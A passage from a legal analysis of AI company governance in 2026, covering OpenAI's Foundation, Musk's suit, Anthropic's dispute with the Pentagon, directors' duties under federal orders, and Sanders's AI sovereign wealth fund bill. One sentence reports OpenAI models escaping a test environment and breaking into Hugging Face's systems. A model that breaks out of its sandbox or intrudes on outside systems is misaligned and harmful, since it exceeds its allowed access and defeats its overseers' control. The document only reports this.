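Other shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so this power is more useful for removing a troublesome director than for taking over the board.

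The committee's powers are hard to assess from outside because OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the committee's right of approval or explained what counts as a safety and security decision. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain credits the committee for this but finds no sign that it has its own staff. The public also doesn't know whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon contract, or what it knew before OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

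The attorneys general have answered mainly by promising to enforce the conditions. California's Rob Bonta said his office would keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Jennings said she was "not shy to go into the courtroom." Both reserved the right to go to court in their documents, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. California's agreement also requires senior PBC executives to be available to meet the state's lawyers every quarter, so Bonta's office can ask about federal demands without first suing.

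Bonta may already be using his powers. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to a coalition that opposed the restructuring, write in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that his office confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI in reply to their public records request. They do not say what the investigation covers.

They also complain that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received fair value for what it gave up. Jennings hired Moelis to analyze the transaction, but her announcement contains no valuation. If a court decided that the Foundation had received too little, it could order the PBC to transfer more shares. A federal conservator who had taken over the PBC by then would inherit the claim against the company, unless Congress had barred such claims.

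### Musk's suit and the rights of donors

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, alleging that it had betrayed the charitable purpose of his gifts. He also applied to California for *relator status*, which lets a private person sue in the attorney general's place. The state refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's court filing *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), so Musk had to rely on his own rights as a donor.

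OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing to sue. Under the older view of charity law, donors cannot enforce a charitable trust after making their gift, and enforcement is mostly left to the attorney general. But California's Supreme Court held in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964) that people with a "special interest" in a charity may sue as well. Gonzalez Rogers concluded in January 2026 that modern California law gives such an interest to a donor who creates a trust, and that Musk's use of intermediaries to make his gifts did not matter. She left for trial whether he had attached conditions to them.

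OpenAI also invoked the internal affairs doctrine, arguing that a California statute on who may sue did not apply to a Delaware nonprofit. The judge disagreed because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, had its main office there and had allegedly breached its duties there. On her reasoning, a control statute that displaced only the law of the state of incorporation would leave much of California charity law in force.

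Fortune (2026) reported that Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving two of his original 26 claims. In May an advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed both remaining claims, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, as untimely. Fortune (2026) noted that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

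The ruling on donors is therefore one trial judge's view, and an appeals court could reject it. A drafter would still be unwise to ignore it, because a statute that barred suits by shareholders and attorneys general might not bar a donor's suit. Musk's delay also might not defeat a new claim about a federal takeover, since that claim would concern recent events.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic also has a public-interest overseer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but unlike the OpenAI Foundation, it is not a charity. Anthropic's 2023 announcement described it as a *purpose trust* under Delaware law, which exists to pursue a stated aim rather than to hold property for particular people. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose only some of its directors, while the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's PBC.

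The role of state officials is also less obvious at Anthropic. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, the company could enforce the trust, and so could shareholders who had owned enough stock for long enough. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company may have revised these terms before it went public in November 2026.

Delaware's attorney general could argue that Anthropic's trust is charitable because it is meant to benefit humanity, and so falls under state supervision. One weakness in this argument is that a charitable trust may not serve private profit, while the trustees are supposed to see that Anthropic balances its public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic has been a for-profit company from the start, so it never had to ask a state's permission to move charitable assets into a business.

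A clause that ended state supervision of charities would therefore have much less effect at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The trust could still be vulnerable to a federal takeover, because a succession clause like the one for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would give a conservator the voting rights attached to the trust's share. If the company can still enforce the trust, the conservator could also use that power against trustees who resisted.

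## 2026: federal demands on Anthropic and the liability of directors who obey

OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal in February 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic for refusing similar work on the government's terms. Neither company appears to have been under a formal order, so Delaware law left both boards free to accept or refuse. A formal order would have changed what the directors could do without legal risk.

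### Anthropic's refusal and the court cases

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction on military use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop all but its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

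Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the government's demands. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from federal work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Rozenshtein pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated its technology as essential. Amodei replied on February 26 that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

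The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He did not invoke the Defense Production Act.

Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) recounts that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. On August 27, she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that they had misused one of the statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary"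 will sabotage a national security system. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked.

The challenge under the other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, went straight to the D.C. Circuit, which refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorized, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request seems to have still been pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court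 would grant it. He noted that the D.C. Circuit had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

If the September ruling stands, refusing the Pentagon will be more expensive. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The company argued in its rehearing petition that the ruling puts others at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). This is a good argument for Anthropic, but it would also help the directors of the next company that gives in, who could cite Anthropic's losses in their defense.

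### What the Defense Production Act could require

Rozenshtein thought that the legality of an order under the Defense Production Act would depend on what the government asked for. If it demanded Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could point out that the model would stay the same and that the act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could answer that it offers nobody Claude on those terms, so the government was demanding a new product, which the act does not clearly authorize. Rozenshtein found both arguments respectable but thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government. Lin's finding that the limits were purely contractual also helps the government a little, because dropping them would not have changed the software.

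The government might instead have ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude without the safeguards trained into it. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and a Commerce Department regulation normally lets companies reject orders for things they do not supply. Forced retraining would also raise the unsettled First Amendment question of whether a developer's training choices are expression. A board's lawyers could reasonably advise that an order to drop contract terms had a fair chance of being upheld in court, and a much better chance than an order to retrain the model.

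The Defense Production Act's main powers were due to lapse in September 2026. Congress seems to have renewed at least some of them, because Trump invoked the act on October 22 to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). His memorandum relied on purchasing and financial tools, which are separate from the power to compel a company to perform a contract. In the past Congress has given those tools and the compulsory power the same expiry date, so the compulsory power probably survived too, but a board that received an order would need to confirm that.

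### Delaware's rule against knowing lawbreaking

Delaware charters corporations only for lawful business, and its judges treat this as a limit on what directors may do for profit. The leading modern case, *In re Massey Energy* (2011), followed an explosion that killed 29 miners in West Virginia. Shareholders asked the Court of Chancery to block Massey's merger, alleging that its directors had tolerated managers who put coal production ahead of safety law. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine declined to block it, but he wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," and that directors are disloyal if they knowingly have the company break the law, even to increase its profits.

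Directors may not treat a legal penalty as a business expense. Willfully disobeying an order under the compulsory part of the Defense Production Act is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for Anthropic, but its directors would still breach their duty of loyalty if they had the company ignore an order they knew was valid.

The oversight duty comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for referrals. Directors must set up a system to monitor risks and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. A federal order does not suspend this duty, though it may leave the board with little to monitor. Lin found that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down, or see what users ask it. The directors could still ask officials to report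 serious failures, and a court would mainly consider whether they had tried.

Two other sections of Delaware's corporation law determine who pays if directors lose a lawsuit. One, Section 102(b)(7), lets a company's charter spare careless directors from paying damages. Since 2022 a charter may also protect senior officers, but only in direct suits. If a chief executive and the board were equally careless in carrying out an order, the chief executive could owe the company damages in a derivative suit while the directors owed nothing.

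Section 145 limits what the company may pay on a director's behalf. If an outsider sues, the company may cover legal costs, settlements and damages for a director who acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct served the company or did not harm it. It may cover criminal fines only if the director also had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. In a derivative suit, the company may ordinarily pay legal costs but not damages, since it would otherwise be compensating itself with its own money. Insurance can cover some of those damages.

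### A valid order, an invalid order and a threat

Suppose an official tells a Delaware developer's board to put a new model on military networks within a week. The board complies, the model fails badly and the company loses $10 billion in value. The shareholders' position depends on the legal force of the official's demand:

| | Valid order | Order that a court later strikes down | Threat without an order |
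|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for complying | Fails | Usually fails | Usually fails, under ordinary Delaware law |
| Injunction against complying | Fails | Possible after the ruling | Possible if the directors were disloyal |
| Damages for self-dealing along the way | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Request for company records | Survives, subject to secrecy rules | Survives, subject to secrecy rules | Survives |
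| Immunity under section 707 | Probably, if it covers shareholder suits at all | Probably, with the same doubt, if the order was issued under the act | Doubtful |

If the order is valid, directors would be disloyal under *Massey* if they knowingly disobeyed it, so a court could hardly call them disloyal for obeying. They still have to look after the company's interests in whatever the order leaves open, so shareholders could sue in the usual way if, for example, the directors made no attempt to negotiate a price with the Pentagon.

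Directors do not usually break the law by obeying an invalid order either. The company could have deployed the model voluntarily, so the deployment remains lawful even if the official had no power to demand it. Directors face more risk when another law forbids what the official wants. If the official demanded customer records that a privacy statute protects, only a valid order could excuse the company from obeying the statute. A board that knew the order was invalid would knowingly break the law by handing over the records.

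In other cases a court would consider what the directors knew when they complied. They may have been unable to predict whether the order would survive in court. In the Anthropic litigation, two courts reached opposite results within a month on closely related designations. The business judgment rule should protect directors who took legal advice and concluded that the order was probably valid, or that fighting it would hurt the company more than obeying it. Shareholders would have a much better case if the company's lawyers had called the order plainly illegal and the directors had complied to win favors from officials. Once a court strikes the order down, the directors can no longer use it to justify keeping the model deployed, and they need to decide again.

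Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum but no order, so Delaware law applied in full. The directors could weigh the threatened harm like any other business risk, much as Intel's directors say they did. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act might have protected them if they had given in, because *Eastern Air Lines* extended it to specific requests backed by a threat to use the act. But Hegseth also threatened a supply chain designation, which is unrelated to the act. A board that gave in after such a meeting would need minutes showing that it feared a compulsory order, not just the loss of federal business. Trump's warning of civil and criminal consequences would have helped the directors even less, since he cited no law that Anthropic would be breaking.

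### Refusing, and complying under protest

Anthropic's directors refused a contract term but did not disobey an order, so *Massey* gives shareholders no claim against them. An informed and disinterested refusal would be hard to challenge, even if a shareholder argued that it lost the company billions of dollars in business. Investors who first bought shares when the company went public in November cannot bring a derivative suit over the refusal, because Section 327 of Delaware's corporation law requires the plaintiff to have owned stock when the alleged wrong took place.

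Refusing a formal order is much riskier. If the directors knew the order was valid, the charter's waiver would not protect them from paying for the company's losses, and the company could not cover their criminal fines. Directors who honestly believed, on legal advice, that the order was invalid would have a good defense to a claim that they knowingly broke the law. But the company would still face penalties if they were wrong, and a prosecutor might view their motives less generously.

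A board that doubts an order can comply under protest and sue at once. Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to do this if it received a formal order, because disobeying carries criminal penalties and a court can sometimes grant a temporary restraining order within days. In 1952 the steel companies obeyed Sawyer's orders under protest, sued, and won in the Supreme Court less than two months after the seizure. Directors who comply under protest should still have immunity under section 707, since it depends on compliance and not on agreement with the order.

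This approach works less well for AI than it did for steel. The government could hand back a steel mill, but a company might never know whether officials had kept a copy of its model, and no judge can reverse a military operation that used the model. If an order would do irreversible damage, the directors should try to get a ruling before the deadline. They don't have to sue, since that is a business decision, and AIG's board was entitled to decide against it in 2013. But they would be wise to record their reasons for not suing, especially if their own lawyers thought the order was legally weak.

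The opposite mistake is to do more than the order requires. Suppose the Pentagon orders a developer to supply a model for planning supply routes, and the board, hoping to please officials, also removes the safeguards for every other military user. The directors could not use the order to justify the extra step, and section 707 would not cover harm that resulted only from it. If the order is ambiguous, the company should ask for clarification in writing.

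### Directors of PBCs and charities

*Massey* also applies to public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC's directors may balance profit against the public benefit when they have a choice, but the balancing rule does not let them disobey a valid order because they think it is bad for humanity. Their position differs more from that of ordinary directors when they face a threat rather than an order, since the safe harbor could protect them whether they gave in or refused. The safe harbor could also support a decision to fight a legally doubtful order that an ordinary board might accept to save money, because PBC directors may consider the public harm as well as the legal bills.

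A charity's directors face a greater legal risk from a state attorney general than from shareholders. As at OpenAI, the attorney general would have a weak case if the directors had obeyed a valid order, and a better one if they had accepted a doubtful order without question. A charity's charter may waive damages, as a business corporation's can, but it is less clear whether the waiver would bind an attorney general suing on the public's behalf. Neither the waiver nor section 707 would stop a suit to remove the directors.

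Threats are the hardest case for the OpenAI Foundation's directors. An ordinary company's directors can give in to avoid losing a valuable contract. The Foundation's directors would have to explain how keeping the contract helped the Foundation's mission, for instance by paying for safety research. An order addressed only to OpenAI's PBC raises another problem, because the Foundation would not itself be obeying it. The Foundation's directors would have to rely on section 707's protection for indirect harm, as a parent company's directors would. No court seems to have considered this.

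### The contractor defenses after Hencely

Directors might also invoke the defenses that courts give to federal contractors. The older one comes from *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A company built dikes for the government on the Missouri River, and a landowner sued because the work had washed away part of his farm. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for doing what the government validly authorized. This defense would help directors who obeyed a valid order exactly. If a court strikes the order down, the defense is weaker than section 707 because it depends on the government having had the authority to issue the order.

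The Supreme Court narrowed the other main defense, from *Boyle*, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative working for Fluor, a military contractor, blew himself up at an American base in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as instructed. Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered brain injuries when he confronted the bomber, sued the company for negligence under South Carolina law. The Fourth Circuit threw out the case because the injury arose from wartime operations under military command.

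The Supreme Court reversed 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do what the plaintiff complains about. He repeated an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not how to build it. The manufacturer can meet that specification and still include a safety feature that state law requires, so it has no defense if it leaves the feature out. An order to deploy a model by Friday is similar if officials do not say which safeguards the company should use.

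Thomas also noted that *Boyle* generally gives no protection when the government buys a stock product. If the Pentagon took Claude as it was, officials would have made no decision about its training, so a claim that Anthropic trained it carelessly could probably go ahead. That reasoning does not extend to a claim that the company should never have deployed the model, because officials made that decision. Directors who had warned officials about the dangers might have a stronger *Boyle* defense after forced retraining to precise federal specifications than after an order to supply the ordinary product.

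*Hencely* concerned a soldier's injuries, so it does not settle how these defenses apply to shareholders. But Thomas stressed that preemption must come from the Constitution or a federal statute, and that courts will rarely create federal rules for private disputes that do not affect the rights and duties of the United States. A shareholder's suit against private directors will often fit that description. The AIG ruling used federal common law to displace the New York Fed's Delaware duties, and *Hencely* makes it harder to extend that ruling to the directors of a private AI company. It also weakens any argument that a military emergency alone displaces state law.

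### Moving the case to federal court

Directors with a federal defense would often prefer a federal judge to decide it. The federal-officer removal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1442, lets federal agencies, federal officers, and anyone "acting under" an officer move a case from state court to federal court. A private defendant must show that it was acting under an officer, that the suit relates to what it did in that role, and that it has a plausible federal defense, though it need not prove that the defense will succeed. One eligible defendant can move the whole case, even if the others object.

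The main dispute is usually whether the defendant was "acting under" a federal officer. In *Watson v. Philip Morris* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a cigarette company did not qualify merely because it tested its products under close federal regulation. A defendant must be helping an officer carry out the government's own work. A developer that supplied a model for military use under a formal order would have a strong claim to meet this test. One that followed general safety rules or joined a voluntary testing program would probably fail, as Tyson did.

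Directors are also harder to defend because the order went to the company, while the shareholder is suing them personally. They could reply that a company can obey only through its board. That seems right if the suit challenges the decision to comply, but less so if it claims that they enriched themselves in the process.

After removal, a federal judge would still apply Delaware's fiduciary rules, along with any federal defense, but would lack the Court of Chancery's long experience of such cases. The removal statute also covers state proceedings that seek a court order to produce documents. A company could therefore try to move an attorney general's suit to enforce a subpoena to federal court. If the attorney general had only sent a letter asking for the same files, there would be no court proceeding to remove.

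## 2026: a Senate bill that would rewrite directors' duties at AI companies

Directors who obey a federal order today have to rely on defenses that Congress and the courts created for banks, factories and military contractors. On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill that would instead change the duties of some directors of AI companies. The bill, S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), is formally a tax bill but would work as a control statute.

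### A tax paid in new shares

The bill would make each large AI company issue the Treasury enough new stock for the government to own half the company. In an example from the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 more, halving every existing shareholder's percentage ownership.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, computing equipment, large models or advanced robotics. It would apply again whenever a company issued more stock, so a company that sold 10 million new shares to investors would owe the Treasury another 10 million shares. A company that underpaid would have to raise the government's stake to 60 percent, which would take 150 new shares for every 100 old ones.

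A company's charter limits how many shares it may issue, and Delaware courts treat stock issued beyond that limit as void. Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the company must issue the Treasury's shares "notwithstanding" its charter, bylaws or other governing documents, including any share limit or approval requirement.

This clause does not mention state statutes, such as Delaware's rule that shareholders must ordinarily vote on raising the limit on shares. Conflict preemption would probably displace that rule anyway, because a company could not both issue the shares on time and wait for a vote that might fail. The bill also avoids the anti-commandeering problem because it imposes a duty only on the company, not on Delaware's officials.

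### How many directors the government would choose

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the government's shares and choose representatives to sit on each company's board. In a June speech, *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), Sanders promised the government "equal representation" on the boards. The bill would require the commission to elect as many representatives as its shares entitle it to, which does not guarantee equal representation.

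With half the votes, the government could win far more than half the board seats. In a contested election, the candidates with the most votes usually win, and some shareholders never vote. If the government voted all its shares and only 80 percent of the other shares were voted, its candidates would win every seat with 50 percent of all shares to their opponents' 40 percent. At a company like OpenAI, where one holder owns all the stock that elects directors, the government could only force a tie.

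### A new purpose for some directors

The bill would require the representatives to advance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its fiduciary clause would make pursuing these goals "a proper purpose consistent with the fiduciary and other duties of a representative," even if it hurts the company or its other shareholders financially.

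Without such a clause, a representative on the board of an ordinary Delaware corporation would have trouble defending a vote to cancel a profitable product purely to save other companies' workers from losing their jobs. The Court of Chancery rejected a similar defense in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). It held that Craigslist's two controlling shareholders, its founder and its chief executive, could not justify a measure against a minority shareholder by saying that it protected the site's public-spirited culture.

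The clause overrides any duty under the law of the company's "jurisdiction of organization," so it applies equally to Anthropic in Delaware and SpaceX in Texas. It also expressly overrides a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests, which lets directors weigh workers' interests against profit but does not let them ignore shareholders altogether.

The clause would give OpenAI's directors different duties from one another. The PBC's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions, as California's agreement requires. A federal representative could also consider jobs and competition because the clause overrides the charter, but the other directors could not because the clause changes only the representatives' duties.

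The bill's goals do not include national security. A representative who supported putting a model on military networks would need to describe the decision as a matter of public safety. That would often be possible, but a shareholder could argue that Congress did not mean public safety to include a military advantage abroad.

### Whom the liability bar protects

The next sentence of the bill forbids "liability or challenge on the ground that it advanced those goals." It protects representatives and any "action of a board of directors taken in accordance with this clause." The word "challenge" makes this broader than section 707 of the Defense Production Act, which covers only damages and penalties, because it would also prevent a shareholder from asking for an injunction.

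It is less clear whether the bar protects directors whom the government did not choose. Suppose five federal representatives and one other director on a ten-member board vote to delay a model for a year because it would put many people out of work. The company loses $20 billion, and a shareholder sues the sixth director for damages.

The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, assumes that the bar covers "agreeing non-government board members." The best argument for this reading is that a board acts only through its directors' votes, so holding the sixth director liable for the vote would be a way of challenging the board's action, which the bill forbids. The argument against it is that Congress would have named only representatives, and the sixth director's duties under state law would not have changed. A court could conclude that the delay stands but that the sixth director can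 be held liable for supporting it.

The Forum's reading is probably better, because otherwise a sensible director would never vote with the representatives. But a director with $20 billion at stake would want a defense that is more certain to succeed.

| Claim over the delayed model | Would the bar stop it? |
|---|---|
| Damages from a federal representative for putting jobs ahead of profit | Yes |
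| An injunction to release the model | Yes, if the objection is to the goal |
| Damages from another director who voted for the delay | Probably, but the wording is unclear |
| Damages from an executive who carried out the delay | Unclear, since the bar does not mention officers |
| Damages from a representative who took a rival's bribe to delay | No |
| A request for the board's records | No |

The bill would bar only claims made "on the ground that" someone advanced the goals. Shareholders could still allege that the directors did not read the relevant reports, or that they used worker welfare as a pretext. The bill would therefore leave much of the duty of care and most of the duty of loyalty in place. But pretext would be hard to prove, because the five goals are so broad that a representative could link almost any decision to one of them.

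### Half of OpenAI's Class N stock

The Treasury would receive half of each class of stock, including classes that carry voting rights but no economic rights. If the OpenAI Foundation still held all the Class N stock when the tax came due, the PBC would have to issue an equal number of Class N shares to the Treasury.

Paragraph 7 of the agreement with the California Attorney General normally requires the PBC to get the Foundation's written approval to do that. The PBC's charter contains the same rule, so the bill would override it. California would also have no right to 21 days' notice, because that right arises only when the Foundation is about to consent to something.

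The Foundation and the Treasury would then have equal votes in electing the PBC's board, so neither could elect a director without the other's agreement. Under section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation law, the current directors would stay until replaced, so a deadlock would favor the Foundation at first. But section 226 lets the Court of Chancery appoint a custodian when divided shareholders fail to elect directors. A federal takeover could therefore end with a Delaware judge choosing who breaks the tie, which Sanders presumably does not intend.

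### The separation rules

The tie might not last long, because another part of the bill could end the Foundation's control. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have to separate each AI company from other kinds of business. Sanders designed these rules for companies like Google, so that the public would get half of the AI business and none of the rest, but two of them would also affect OpenAI.

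The first rule bars any entity "engaged in any business" other than AI from holding an AI company. According to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission*, the Foundation plans to spend an initial $25 billion on health research and on protecting society from AI's risks. It could argue that giving away money is not a business. Read literally, the rule would force Microsoft and every investment fund to sell their OpenAI shares, so a court might look for a way to narrow it. If the court read "held" to mean "controlled," the investors could keep their shares, but the Foundation would still have a problem.

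The other rule would bar an AI company from sharing any director or officer with an entity that is not an AI company. This rule is harder to avoid because it applies whether or not the entity is a business. Almost all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, and each would have to give up one of the two seats.

The Foundation might argue that it is an AI company too, since the bill's definition includes activities "related to" AI services. But the bill would then bar it from conducting any other business, possibly including its health grants.

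### What the bill leaves to the attorneys general

The bill's operative parts do not mention charities, charitable trusts or state attorneys general. The separation rules, which would weaken charitable control the most, also have no "notwithstanding" clause, so the FTC would have to rely on conflict preemption. Its order would go to the PBC, which has no obvious power to make the Foundation sell. Under paragraph 2 of California's agreement, only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

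If the Foundation did sell, state charity law would apply to almost everything about the sale except whether it had to happen. The directors would need to get a fair price and use the money for the Foundation's purpose. The Foundation's ordinary shares, about 26 percent of the PBC, would be worth roughly $325 billion at the valuation OpenAI has been seeking, and perhaps half that once buyers allowed for the Treasury's new shares. Selling so much stock in 90 days would be difficult, and the attorneys general could sue if the directors accepted a poor offer. The sale would probably count as consent to a change of control, so California and Delaware would still get their 21 days' notice.

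The bill's fiduciary clause would not help the Foundation's directors in such a suit. It covers the boards of companies in which the government holds stock, and the Foundation has no stock to tax.

Some of the charity's influence might also survive the sale. The Foundation's safety committee gets its right to approve the PBC's safety decisions from the contract described in paragraph 9 of the agreement, not from the Class N stock. The separation rules don't clearly bar such a contract, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, could stay because he is not a PBC director. Unless the unpublished contract ends when the Foundation sells, a charity supervised by two states could still halt a model's release at a company half owned by the Treasury. If Sanders wants federal representatives to have the final say on safety, he would need to address that contract.

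### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects its directors through a single Class T share, and the founders' 50.1 percent of the vote comes from a single Class F share, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains. (Anthropic also has Class N stock, but it mostly has no votes and is unrelated to OpenAI's.)

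For every existing share, the Treasury would get a new one of the same class, giving it half the votes in each class. It could block the trust from electing new Class T directors but could not elect any by itself. The founders' special shares and the public's shares elect the remaining directors, and the Treasury would win those seats if any other shareholder failed to vote or voted with it.

The separation rules threaten Anthropic's trust less than OpenAI's Foundation, because the trust does not run a business. The ban on shared directors could still be awkward, since as written it would apply to an Anthropic director who also sat on a university's board. Amazon and Google might have to sell their Anthropic stock.

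The bill does not change the trustees' duties. If the trustees made a deal with the Treasury to break a tie, anyone entitled to enforce the trust could still ask whether the deal served the trust's purpose.

### Fighting the tax in court

The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill's constitutionality. They would have two serious arguments. The first is that the bill imposes a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The Supreme Court has treated taxes on owning property as direct. Sanders calls this tax an excise on AI activity, but the amount depends on a company's stock, not on how much AI work it does.

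The second argument is that the government would be taking property without paying for it. Taxes are not ordinarily takings, but a demand for half of a company's stock looks somewhat like the demand in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). In that case, the Court held that the government had to pay growers for the part of their raisin crop it made them hand over. The government could answer that the company would lose no assets, since it would only be issuing new shares.

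Calling the measure a tax would give the government a procedural advantage. The Anti-Injunction Act of 1867 generally bars suits to stop the collection of a federal tax, so a company would probably have to issue the shares and then sue to get them back. By then, federal representatives could be on the board that decides whether to continue the suit. If they persuaded the board to drop the suit and tied that decision to one of the five goals, the liability bar might protect it.

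Ordinary shareholders could struggle to take over the case, because a claim that stock was issued too cheaply usually belongs to the company, as it did in the AIG litigation. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders would have a better argument for suing in their own right, because they would lose control that no other shareholder had.

### The 5 percent alternative

OpenAI has reportedly suggested giving the federal government a much smaller stake of 5 percent, with other leading developers doing the same. The *Financial Times* described the early talks in July 2026, in a story carried by The Irish Times as *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). The 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026).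 The government might hold the shares in a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and it was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals would agree (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026)).

NBC Palm Springs adds that a deal of this size would probably need an act of Congress. If that act only let the Treasury accept the shares and pay out the dividends, state law would stay in force. OpenAI's directors would have to justify the gift under Delaware's rules for PBCs, and the attorneys general could object if the Foundation gave away its own shares. Shareholders could sue much as Paisner has over Intel, although OpenAI's directors would find it harder to say that officials forced them into a deal that OpenAI itself proposed.

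The two plans also have different aims. The 5 percent stake OpenAI proposed would share some of the money but give the government little influence. Sanders told reporters he wanted to go further than OpenAI's Sam Altman and give the public "the ability to stand up and say no," according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. A representative bound by ordinary fiduciary duties could oppose a decision only in the company's interest, so Sanders's plan, unlike OpenAI's, needs the fiduciary clause.

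### Should the government have directors?

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, and that a few billionaires should not decide how to use them. His office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the commission would block decisions that hurt Americans. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, disclosing more than most large shareholders do. The campaign group MoveOn has started *Tell Congress*, a petition supporting the bill.

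The American Action Forum worries that fear of the government would make the other directors change their votes. It also objects to one commission choosing directors at competing companies. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every representative has the same goals. The concern is fair, because a representative at each of five companies could decide to delay similar models for the sake of workers without speaking to the others, and the effect on customers would be much like that of a cartel.

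R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* wrongly describes the tax as falling on companies' gross receipts and taking money they could reinvest. Receipts only determine which companies must pay, and those companies pay in stock. The real threat to investment is that the Treasury would receive a free share for every new share investors bought.

R Street, a free-market think tank, is more persuasive about the commission's conflict of interest. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5 percent a year, or about $350 billion. Sanders says the money would come from company dividends but admits that many AI companies are unprofitable. R Street expects presidents to push the companies for quick returns before elections. A representative would then have to choose between holding back a risky model and funding voters' checks,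 and the liability bar would make either choice hard to challenge.

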